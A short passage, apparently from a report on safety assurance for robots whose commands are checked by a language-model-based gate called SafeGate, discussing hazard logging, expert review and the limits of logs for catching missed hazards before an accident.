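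For medical devices, *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (2026) recommends that experts check the evidence for each generated hazard and record their decision and reasons. It also calls for a new analysis when the software changes or complaints come in. A robot maker could follow these recommendations for its rules and templates, but not for every request.

SafeGate reports which rule led to each decision and which hazards triggered it. The tool from Tetteh and colleagues logs every call to the model and requires engineers to give a written reason for distributing a report with unresolved errors. After an accident, a maker with such logs could find out whether the model missed the hazard, a template was wrong or a camera misread a label. It could then correct all its robots within days, whereas a factory could not correct its competitors' cells. But the maker may not find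 the error in the logs before an accident, because a command that SafeGate authorised after missing a hazard looks the same there as a safe one.
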